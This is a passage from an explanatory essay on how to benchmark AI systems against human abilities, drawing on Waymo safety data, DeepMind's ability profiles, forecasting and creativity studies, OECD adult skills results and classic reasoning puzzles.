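Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has published the best-known comparisons with human drivers, and AGI Society includes them among the established benchmarks for AI outside text. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a detailed one in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered the 56.7 million miles Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers compared the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting the human rate for differences in where the cars drove and for crashes not reported to the police.

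Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The serious-injury figure is the least certain because those crashes are rare. Waymo later extended its count to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90%.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver in those cities. But the benchmark includes the drunk and distracted drivers whom the British government wanted to exclude. The reduction is large enough that the cars plausibly beat careful drivers too, but the results don't compare the two directly, and they come from American roads.

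An earlier Waymo study tried to model a careful driver. In 2022, its researchers reconstructed 16 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened with either Waymo's system or an unimpaired human who always had their eyes on the danger. The simulated human avoided 10 of the crashes (62.5%) and Waymo's system avoided 12 (75%). Waymo's lead looks much smaller when the human is paying attention, and it comes from a small simulation that the company ran itself.

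### Whether the bar keeps moving

One objection to a higher human standard is that people raise the bar each time AI clears it. People treated chess as a proxy for thinking until the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then it mattered less. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that once machines acquire an ability that seemed uniquely human, people downgrade it to something mechanical so that humanity stays special. Scientific American cites all three, and suggests that today's models would have astonished, and perhaps frightened, people in the 1990s. Hendrycks and colleagues, who set a demanding standard themselves, also call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost".

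The charge is partly fair. If someone once said that holding a conversation would prove a machine intelligent, and now says that only expert work would, we can reasonably ask what changed. Sometimes the change is justified. People took chess as a sign of general thinking because human players can do so much else. Deep Blue then played superb chess but could do nothing else, which showed that chess was weak evidence of general thinking. That is a reason to change the test, but it doesn't justify demanding ever higher scores for the same purpose.

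The other reply is that different decisions need different bars, so passing one needn't lower the rest. Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI determined that the model could reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. That decision did not depend on whether Astra matched a typical adult or a median accountant. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly treat AI that can mount sophisticated cyberattacks as a separate milestone that could come before or after AGI.

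The same reply applies to sceptics who choose a low bar. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra fails at. He may be right, and such failures would be a good reason to doubt that Astra has matched all human abilities. But they would be of little help to a company deciding whether Astra can check its accounts, which an eight-year-old can't do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind framework that compares AI with adults who have at least a secondary education, also warns that tests of general mental abilities can't replace testing a system on the work it will do.

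Allowing a different standard for each decision makes it easier to cheat, because people can pick the standard that suits them after seeing the results. The best protection is to choose the human to compare against, the tasks and the required score in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act chooses the human in advance. A company seeking approval for a self-driving car there knows that beating the average driver may not be enough, and regulators can't later require it to match a racing driver.

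## The case against any single human level

The typical-adult standard and the expert standard both compare a system with one kind of person. A third camp thinks any such comparison is a mistake, because a machine's abilities don't go together the way a person's do. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. In a person, those results would suggest severe amnesia.

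Critics of a single human level prefer an ability profile, which compares a system's score on each ability with the distribution of human scores. A profile might show that a system reasons better than 90% of adults and plans better than 30% of them. Researchers can report both results without deciding whether the system is "human-level" overall.

### Ten scores in place of one

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a detailed version of this idea in March 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

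Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that developers can't train on the answers, and should come in several formats because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. If the system can search the internet, the people must be able to as well. Otherwise a test of memory for historical events would compare a person's memory with a search engine. Finally, the testers would calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

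Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a high-school diploma in the United States. They want to know how systems will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people develop through schooling.

Counting only adults who finished secondary school raises the median. Suppose that 20% of a country's adults didn't finish, and that all of them score in the bottom half on some test. Without them, the median person is at the 60th percentile of all adults (the excluded 20% plus half of the remaining 80%). On an IQ-style scale, that is about 104 instead of 100. If half the country's adults didn't finish, the median could rise as far as the 75th percentile, or 110.

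Those are upper limits, because the median moves less if some of the excluded adults score well. It hardly moves for abilities that have little to do with schooling, which may include recognising a voice. So the condition probably shifts the ten medians by different amounts. A system at the 50th percentile for both reasoning and perception might be further above the typical adult in reasoning than in perception.

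Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems. They think existing tests aren't good enough to produce real profiles, partly because so many are public, and they see large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how much a weakness in one faculty matters in practice. A system that can't plan would probably struggle with long tasks, but this hasn't been shown yet.

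### A scale based on how rare success is

Percentiles stop being informative near the top. A system that beats everyone in a sample of 1,000 gets the same mark whether one person in 2,000 could match it or nobody could. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a scale that keeps going. They give each test item a level:

L = −log_B(p)

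Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer the item correctly, and B is the base, which sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, an item that everyone can solve is at level 0, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and one that only a person in a hundred can solve is at level 2. An item that 3% of people would solve falls between the last two:

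L = −log(0.03) / log(10) ≈ 1.5

If B is 5.1, success becomes only about five times rarer with each level, so the same item gets a higher number:

L = −log(0.03) / log(5.1) ≈ 2.2

The scales have different bases because their steps can differ in size. Romero and colleagues started from existing rubrics for 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, which describe what an item demands at each level from 0 to 5. The rubrics' designers had assumed, as a rule of thumb, that each level would be ten times rarer than the one below. When Romero and colleagues compared the levels with estimated success rates, the factor was about 5.1 for knowledge, 17 for attention and only 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Moving up a level is therefore a much bigger achievement in attention than in spatial reasoning, but comparing a system's raw levels would not show this.

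The formula gives odd results when the base is close to 1. With the fitted base for spatial reasoning, an item that 3% of people solve would be at level 15 on a scale meant to stop at about 5. Romero and colleagues take the low bases as a sign that the rubrics for those abilities need harder items at the top.

The calculation depends on p, which has to be estimated because nobody has given these items to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues took results from tests that large groups had already sat and asked language models to estimate worldwide results from them. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in an international survey could work out a man's walking speed from a formula. The researchers gave a model the question, that figure and a description of the pupils, then asked what percentage of people worldwide would get it right, taking into account age,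 schooling, forgetting and health.

To check the method, the researchers gave models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger test-takers, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test, which the researchers already knew. A natural baseline is to assume that everyone did as well as the subgroup. The errors below are average differences between the predicted and true success rates, so 0.03 means three percentage points.

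| Test | Error with no adjustment | Error with a model's adjustment | Models that improved on no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | 0.068 | 0.030 to 0.043 | 5 of 5 |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 0.129 | 0.121 to 0.164 | 2 of 5 |

The adjustment clearly helped on the reasoning puzzles. On the school items, three of the five models made the estimates worse and the other two barely improved them. All five models' predictions also matched the relative difficulty of the school items less closely than the unadjusted scores did, correlating with the true rates at 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted scores.

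The good result applies only to predicting a whole sample from part of it, which is much easier than predicting the world from a sample made up largely of students, most of them in the United States. The world rates are language models' inferences, which no one has checked against observation, and they differ from model to model. On the ICAR items, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the sample's actual results by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok 3's differed by 34. The school data are another reason for caution, because the models predicted relative difficulty moderately well for a group of mostly Western countries, but their predictions were almost useless for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

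Romero and colleagues argue that a reference population is a convention, like the length of the metre, so the exact choice isn't very important. That is a fair defence of using the world's population as the unit, but if the estimates of what that population can do are wrong, the levels will still be in the wrong places.

Their choice of population also has the opposite effect to DeepMind's. As they point out, the whole world includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so this version of "human level" may be easier for AI to reach than one based on healthy, educated adults. Even a profile with many scores depends on which people are chosen for comparison.

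### Creativity, forecasting and common sense

A few studies have ranked models among large numbers of people on a single ability. They give some idea of what a real profile would contain and how easily people could misread it.

The largest comparison of human and model creativity uses the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A computer scores the answer by the average distance in meaning between the words. For instance, "rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer". *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 did best when the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, and its average of 85.6 was then higher than 72% of the human scores. No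 model tested, including some released as late as mid-2025, reached the average of the top half of people.

A second dataset gives roughly the same result. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, report a mean score of 80.86 and a standard deviation of 6.58 for 26,585 people. If those scores follow a bell curve, 85.6 would be at about the 76th percentile. They also tested 35 models of very different sizes. Larger models tended to score higher, but the gains shrank as the models grew.

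GPT-4's score on this task does not establish that it is more creative than about 70% of people. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) also tested nouns drawn at random from a dictionary-like database, a method that involves no creativity. On their preferred measure of distance, no family of models beat the random nouns at any temperature. A random-number generator has no associations to escape. The task works for people because they find it hard to escape their own associations, and those who manage it tend to do well on other tests of creativity.

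Nakajima and colleagues then changed the task so that the ten words also had to relate to a cue. One model's words for "unity" included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random nouns fail this version because they are unrelated to the cue. The change also altered the ranking of models. Smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and varied their words less.

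Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that every model scored higher when asked for different words than when asked for any ten words, which is evidence that the models weren't just producing noise. They also say that researchers need to do more work before interpreting the scores as creativity in the human sense. The percentile also doesn't measure how often a model repeats words across lists. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. A single list from GPT-4 looks more original than most people's, but GPT-4's lists are much more alike than lists from different people.

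Forecasting is harder to fake, because nobody knows the answers when the questions are set. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores probability forecasts of future events using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

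In the original results from ForecastBench (2025), covering 498 questions, the public scored 0.121 and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, scored 0.096. The models of the time were behind both groups. Since then they have moved quickly:

- By October 2025 the public had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. Superforecasters were still first, with 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). These scores include an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the original ones.
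- In early 2026 the lead was 0.017, or about a year of progress at the models' recent pace. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with a wide margin of error.
- They got there sooner. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as described in Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events and call for more judgement.

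The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the newer systems answered. Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the comparison is partly an extrapolation. It adds that its forecasters had little time to answer many questions, and that developers now know what types of question to prepare for. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts the first objection and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

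A direct contest supports the institute's conclusion that the two are about level. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier they had won by about 20. The individual results were less even, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

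None of this gives a percentile for the typical adult. The human scores on ForecastBench are calculated from a group's median forecast on each question. Individual errors partly cancel out in the median, so the public's 0.121 is probably better than a typical member of the public would achieve alone. The best systems are therefore probably further ahead of the typical adult than the leaderboard suggests.

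The results for common sense are very different. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) used 4,407 everyday statements in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. Each of 2,046 online workers saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers asked 35 language models the same questions. The score combines how often a respondent agrees with the majority and how often they correctly predict what the majority thinks. It is the square root of the product of the two rates, so someone who agrees with the majority 80% of the time and predicts its view 90% of the time scores about 85%.

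Nguyen and colleagues then compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had seen. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. Most of the models are now old, though they included GPT-5. Newer ones might do better, but it isn't safe to assume so. Larger models generally scored higher within a family, but a model's score was not significantly correlated with how much users liked its answers in a popular online comparison.

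The scores measure how close someone is to majority opinion among American-style online workers, so a thoughtful person with unusual views would also score low. For example, only 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up", and a model that disagreed lost credit for siding with the other nine. Nguyen and colleagues don't treat the majority as correct. They argue that people differ so much on "obvious" matters that a single figure for human performance makes no sense, and that a model's place in the distribution is more informative.

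These results don't add up to one system's profile, because the studies tested different models, in different years, against different groups of people.

### What a chatbot's IQ score means

In July 2026 the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) that several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on an IQ test. In the headline, the site described GPT-5.6 as the first model to pass the "genius line" of 130 and as cleverer than 99% of people. A person with that score would indeed rank above about 99% of her peers.

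The score depends on the test. Tracking AI, the website that produced the score, uses a public puzzle test from Mensa Norway and a private set of questions that it keeps offline so that models can't have memorised the answers. GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the private set. On the public test, OpenAI's o3 had already scored 136 in 2025, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported 150 for a model older than GPT-5.6. Treating the two tests as the same would make it look as if OpenAI's models had lost 14 IQ points.

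Keeping the questions private stops a chatbot from memorising the answers. It is still a mistake to read its IQ score like a person's, because psychologists have established IQ's links to other abilities only in people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares this mistake to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. A reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

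They explain the problem with a standard model of how a hidden trait affects the answer to a test question:

X = α + λξ + ε

In the equation X = α + λξ + ε, X is the score on a question, ξ is the trait, λ is how strongly the question reflects the trait, α is a baseline and ε is noise. Psychologists estimate α and λ from people's answers. A test can compare two groups fairly only if it has "measurement invariance", meaning that members with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. If λ is large for people but close to zero for models, the question measures the trait well in people but barely measures it in models.

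A model can get human-like scores on a personality test by giving the same answer to every statement. Suppose it always answers "agree", worth 4 out of 5. It gets 4 for agreeing that it is talkative, but only 2 for agreeing that it is quiet, because the test scores that statement in reverse. Its average is 3, close to the averages of real people, which ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. This result would misleadingly suggest that the model has an ordinary human personality.

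In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet points out that developers can also study the puzzles in human intelligence tests, work out the general solution themselves and write it into a program, as one developer did in the 1960s with a program called ANALOGY. Chollet proposes using psychologists' methods to build new tests for machines that focus on how well a system acquires new skills instead of what it already knows.

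The score of 136 is still evidence that GPT-5.6 can solve abstract puzzles that most people can't, including puzzles it probably hasn't seen. That conclusion needs no assumption about general intelligence. Ability profiles call for the same caution. If a model beats 72% of people on a word task, calling it more creative than 72% of people assumes that the task measures the same thing in models and people. Burnell and colleagues reduce this risk by using many different tasks for each faculty, but they can't remove it without checking how models' scores on those tasks relate to what the models do elsewhere.

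### Decisions that need a yes or no

The obvious objection to profiles is that they don't produce a decision. A regulator has to approve or refuse a system, and a hospital has to decide whether to buy it. If someone must eventually reduce ten percentiles to a yes or no, it may seem simpler to use a single human level from the start.

A yes-or-no decision doesn't require a single score, though, because it can use a separate minimum for each ability that matters. A pilot, for example, needs both good enough eyesight and sufficient knowledge of the regulations. If an airline averaged the two, a pilot could qualify through her knowledge of the regulations even if she couldn't see the runway.

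Burnell and colleagues suggest what such a rule might look like for general ability. They consider a system to have a significant weakness if it scores below the human median on even one of ten faculties, and they expect a system that scores above the median on all ten to do well in many real situations.

Requiring a machine to reach the human median on all ten faculties is far more demanding than asking it to match a typical adult. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, but if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.30, the average for diverse mental tests, and scores followed a bell curve, still only about 4% of people would pass. A definition of general intelligence that included ordinary adults would need much lower minimums. On the same assumptions, about half of people would pass if the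 minimum were the 10th percentile on every faculty.

The right minimums for a particular job are harder to choose, because researchers know little about how scores on the faculties translate into performance at work. A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes should therefore still test it on patients' notes. If the summaries leave out important details, a profile could help the developers find out whether the cause is poor memory, poor attention or a failure to understand the text.

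## What typical adults can do on tests of reading, number and reasoning

The best measurements of what ordinary people can do come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs about once a decade. In the latest round, which ended in 2023, about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies took tests on a tablet while an interviewer supervised. The tests covered literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal when the method isn't obvious and conditions may change.

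The OECD places people and questions on the same 500-point scale, so a person's score indicates which questions she could probably answer, regardless of how well other people do.

### Where the middle of the scale falls

The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports average scores of 260 for literacy, 263 for numeracy and 251 for problem solving. The standard deviation for literacy is 55. The OECD divides the scale into levels to make the scores easier to interpret. The table shows the percentage of adults at each level, averaged across participating OECD countries.

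| Level | Score | Literacy | Numeracy | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 176 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 176 to 225 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 226 to 275 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 38.5 |
| 3 | 276 to 325 | 30.9 | 30.6 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 326 to 375 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 5.0 (top level) |
| 5 | 376 and over | 1.1 | 1.7 | None |

The median adult is at Level 2 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. In literacy, 26% of adults are at Level 1 or below and 57.4% are at Level 2 or below. The corresponding figures are 24.9% and 55.5% in numeracy, and 29.2% and 67.7% in problem solving.

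If adults are spread evenly within Level 2, the median literacy score is:

226 + 50 × (50 − 26.0) / 31.4 ≈ 264

That is in the upper half of the level, about 12 points short of Level 3.

### What the levels feel like

The easiest reading questions test whether people understand a single sentence. In one example from *PIAAC Sample Items*, published by Ireland's Central Statistics Office, readers decide whether "Three girls ate the song" makes sense. Most adults who score below Level 1 can answer questions like this.

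The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes harder questions from the survey itself, with their difficulty scores:

- **Level 1 (215 points).** A short section of a brochure describes an electric bicycle rental scheme. The reader has to find how many bases for bicycles there are in the city. The brochure gives the number, but it has no headings and contains several other numbers.
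- **Level 2 (270 points).** A community recycling website has six pages. The reader has to find out how residents order a recycling cart. The answer is under Frequently Asked Questions, which isn't obvious from the page names, and that page mentions carts several times.
- **Level 3 (325 points).** A factory employee describes taking an online course, and an advertisement lists the advantages of online learning. The reader has to pick out the advantages that the employee's experience supports, although he never puts them in the advertisement's words.
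- **Level 4 (362 points).** An article covers a study of pedalling devices that fit under a desk, and four people blog about using one. The reader has to find a statement that both the study's director and one particular blogger would agree with. Some of the wrong options are true of only one of them, or of a different blogger.

Anyone can try sample questions online. *What PIAAC Measures*, from the US education statistics agency (NCES), explains that survey participants never answered the newest ones, so these have only an estimated difficulty and no official level.

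On this scale, a person has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals her score, a better chance on easier questions and a worse chance on harder ones. Someone "at Level 2" can therefore miss some questions at or below that level and answer some above it correctly. The typical reader's score of about 264 lies between the two columns below.

| Literacy questions at | Chance of success with a score of 250 | With a score of 275 |
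|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 90% | 95% |
| Level 2 | 67% | 76% |
| Level 3 | 40% | 54% |
| Level 4 | 7% | 14% |

A typical adult can therefore answer almost half of Level 3 questions and about one in nine at Level 4. The question about the online course is the hardest at Level 3, so she is less likely to answer it than the average question at that level.

Numeracy follows a similar pattern. At Level 1, people add up three daily distances to get the length of a bike tour. At Level 3, they look at a table of arrivals at a zoo's four gates and decide which hour most needs extra staff. At Level 4, they work out how long an electric car takes to recover its higher price. If it costs €6,300 more than a diesel and saves 8 cents a kilometre, an owner who drives 15,000 kilometres a year saves €1,200 a year and recovers the difference in five years and three months. The arithmetic is easy with a calculator,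 but people have to work out for themselves which numbers to divide. A typical adult gets between a quarter and a third of Level 4 numeracy questions right.

These results give some support to Hanson's claim that clever people overestimate the public. Many professionals would consider comparing an article with a blog ordinary reading, but only about 12% of adults read well enough to do it reliably. Still, the typical adult is far from illiterate. She can usually find what she needs on an unfamiliar website, and she has a fair chance with texts that require some inference.

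### Whether the survey underrates people

Some adults may score low because they don't speak the language of the test. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* puts 31% of adults at Level 1 or below in literacy or numeracy. Of those 31 percentage points, 1.6 come from people who were given only a short doorstep interview because of a language barrier, and whose scores the OECD estimated from their backgrounds. Nearly a third of the people interviewed this way had a post-secondary qualification, so many of them probably read well in another language. Another 1.6 points come from people who answered the background questions but didn't take the test. The remaining 28 or so come from people who took the test, though some took it in a second language.

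*Literacy Skills at and Around Level 2 of the PIAAC Cycle 2* (Rouet, Britt and Richter, 2025) cites research in which knowing a lot about a topic could make up for weak verbal ability. The PIAAC survey avoids specialised texts so that nobody has an unfair advantage. A mechanic at Level 2 may therefore read a repair manual better than her score suggests, and better than a Level 4 reader who knows nothing about engines.

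People may also not have tried very hard, since nothing depended on their scores. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth and colleagues, 2011) combined experiments that rewarded some people for doing well on an IQ test. It found that rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations on average, or nearly 10 IQ points, and by more among people who started with low scores. *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way* (Bates and Gignac, 2022) later reported three randomised experiments with 1,201 adults and estimated a much smaller gain of about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points.

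The typical adult's level depends on which estimate we use. If rewards affected scores on the OECD's literacy test as they affect IQ scores, Duckworth's figure would add about 35 points to the median of 264, which would put the typical adult in the middle of Level 3. The later figure would add 9 points, which would leave the typical adult near the top of Level 2. The later experiments are the better guide because they tested ordinary adults, but the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is not exact.

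### Wason's four cards

Psychologists have also given people reasoning puzzles that need almost no knowledge for decades. The most famous is the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In one version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

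The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Most people want to turn over the 4, but nothing on the back of it could break the rule, because consonants can have even numbers too.

Only five of the first 128 students Wason tested solved his card selection task (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021, *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*). Almost half chose A and 4, and a third chose A alone. Some still insisted that the 7 was irrelevant after turning it over and finding an A.

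*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments. With abstract rules about letters and numbers, 19% of answers were correct. That figure is probably too high, because it counts only the four most common combinations of cards. In one experiment, 20 of 351 people answered correctly, which is 6% of everyone but 9% of those who chose one of those four combinations.

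People do much better on the card puzzle when the rule has a different subject, even though the logic is the same. The success rate was 29% for everyday rules, such as ones about destinations and means of transport, and 64% for rules about what people may or must do. For example, if the rule is that beer drinkers have to be over 19, most people see that they should check the age of the person with a beer and what the 16-year-old is drinking.

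Familiarity seems to account for part of the gain. Bruckmaier and colleagues gave both kinds of puzzle to 2,643 pupils aged 16 to 18 in Luxembourg. Only 14% solved the abstract version, and 29% solved one about whether letters to the United States had a large enough stamp. The improvement was much smaller than with the beer version. Ragni and colleagues note that some rules, including postal ones, help only people who already know them.

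People who received feedback over repeated rounds also learned from their mistakes and began to look for cards that could break the rule, according to the later journal version of the meta-analysis, whose abstract appears in Khemlani (2018), *50 years of the selection task*.

A typical adult can therefore apply this piece of logic to a familiar social rule but usually not to arbitrary symbols. A model would look very different depending on which of these results served as the human baseline. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that the content of a problem also affects how well models reason, so a fair comparison requires giving people and models the same version.

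### Errors that may be sensible

Some psychologists deny that the usual answer to Wason's puzzle is a mistake. *Optimal data selection*, by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, argues that the most common choices are rational if people are looking for the most informative evidence instead of trying to refute the rule.

Suppose you suspect that a restaurant's oysters make people ill. You would ask people who ate the oysters how they feel, and ask people who are ill what they ate. You wouldn't phone thousands of healthy people to check whether any had eaten oysters, although one healthy oyster-eater would refute the claim that oysters always make people ill. Asking people who are ill is like turning over the 4, and phoning healthy people is like turning over the 7. When oyster-eating and illness are both rare, asking people who are ill is far more informative.

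This explains why people might bring a good habit to the puzzle, but the 4 is still the wrong card, because the instructions are about four particular cards and turning over the 7 is no harder than turning over the 4. People need the logical strategy when they check a contract or a computer program for violations.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made a broader case against treating such puzzles as proof that people are irrational. One of his examples is the Linda problem, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People are told that Linda studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In the original research, 80 to 90% chose the second, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Gigerenzer replies that in conversation "probable"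 can mean something like "plausible", and that listeners reasonably assume a speaker has mentioned Linda's politics for a reason. When researchers ask people to imagine 200 women like Linda and count how many are in each group, many more answer correctly.

Gigerenzer's group also showed that people reason much better about risk when they see counts instead of probabilities. In a problem that uses counts, 100 out of 10,000 people might have a disease. A test detects 80 of them but also wrongly flags 950 of the 9,900 healthy people. Of the 1,030 people who test positive, 80 are ill, or about 8%. Across 35 studies, people solved about 4% of problems like this when they were given probabilities and about 24% when they were given counts. The pupils in Luxembourg solved 2% with probabilities and 10 or 11% with counts.

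People thus show more ability on better-worded puzzles than on the originals. But most still fail even when the puzzles use counts, so the wording is only part of the problem.

The Luxembourg study gives another reason to treat failure on a single puzzle, such as Wason's cards, as weak evidence that someone reasons badly in general. Pupils who solved one of the classic versions were hardly more likely to solve the others, and Bruckmaier and colleagues suspect that many of the correct answers were close to random. Results on the easier versions were somewhat more closely related.

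### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

This is the first question in the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). Each question has a tempting wrong answer that a few seconds of checking would expose. Of the 3,428 people he tested, 17% got all three right and 33% got none. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half of the students got all three. Most of the participants were students, so these figures don't directly measure how typical adults perform.

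Even careful people can get the questions wrong, because they need some arithmetic as well as a willingness to check, and a person who doubts her first answer may not know how to find a better one. Retaking the test helps very little. In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) studied 14,053 online workers who took the test up to 25 times. Each extra attempt added only 0.024 correct answers on average, and the whole gain came from a minority who kept spending time on the questions.

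In 2023, Andrew Meyer and Frederick returned to the puzzle in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, which reports 59 studies with over 73,000 participants. Many people stuck with 10 cents even when the researchers showed them arithmetic that ruled it out. Some people do catch the error when they slow down, but others don't, so Sarah Constantin's suggestion that people on autopilot miss what they would catch when concentrating is only partly right about this puzzle.

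### What people keep from school

Nearly all adults in rich countries have studied algebra, but many can no longer do it. *Lifetime maintenance of high school mathematics content* (Bahrick and Hall, 1991) tested people up to half a century after they had taken algebra at an American high school. Those who had gone on to calculus or beyond at university had forgotten very little after fifty years, even if they hadn't practised since, while those who had done just as well at school but took no mathematics at university scored little better than if they had guessed.

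This is probably because university students had used algebra for several more years, often as a tool for something else, which most adults never do. School grades are therefore a poor guide to what a typical 50-year-old can do in mathematics, and an AI system that passes a school algebra exam may already be better at algebra than most people who once passed it.

The survey provides a rough check on more general skills because its two rounds tested people born in the same years at different ages. In nearly half of the countries, older groups lost more than 20 points in literacy between rounds. Groups who reached their early thirties often gained. Work and further study probably keep some skills in use, while others fade.

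People usually relearn material faster than they learned it the first time, so an adult who has forgotten algebra might recover much of it in a few weeks. A test taken without preparation doesn't measure this ability to relearn. That limitation matters mainly to people comparing AI with what a median person could learn to do.

### A yardstick that moves

The typical adult's performance on cognitive tests changed between 1950 and 2023. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) traced the Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores, across 31 countries and more than a century. Overall scores rose by about 2.8 points a decade. Scores rose by about 4.1 points a decade on tests of abstract reasoning with unfamiliar material and by 2.1 on tests of acquired knowledge.

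In some places the rise has since reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian men's scores on military service tests rose among those born up to the mid-1970s and then fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so a change in which families were having children can't explain it. Something about how people grew up, such as schooling or leisure, must have changed, though the study doesn't show what.

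Adult literacy has also stopped improving in most places. The OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares the 2023 results with those from the previous round, six to eleven years earlier, in the 27 countries and economies that took part in both.

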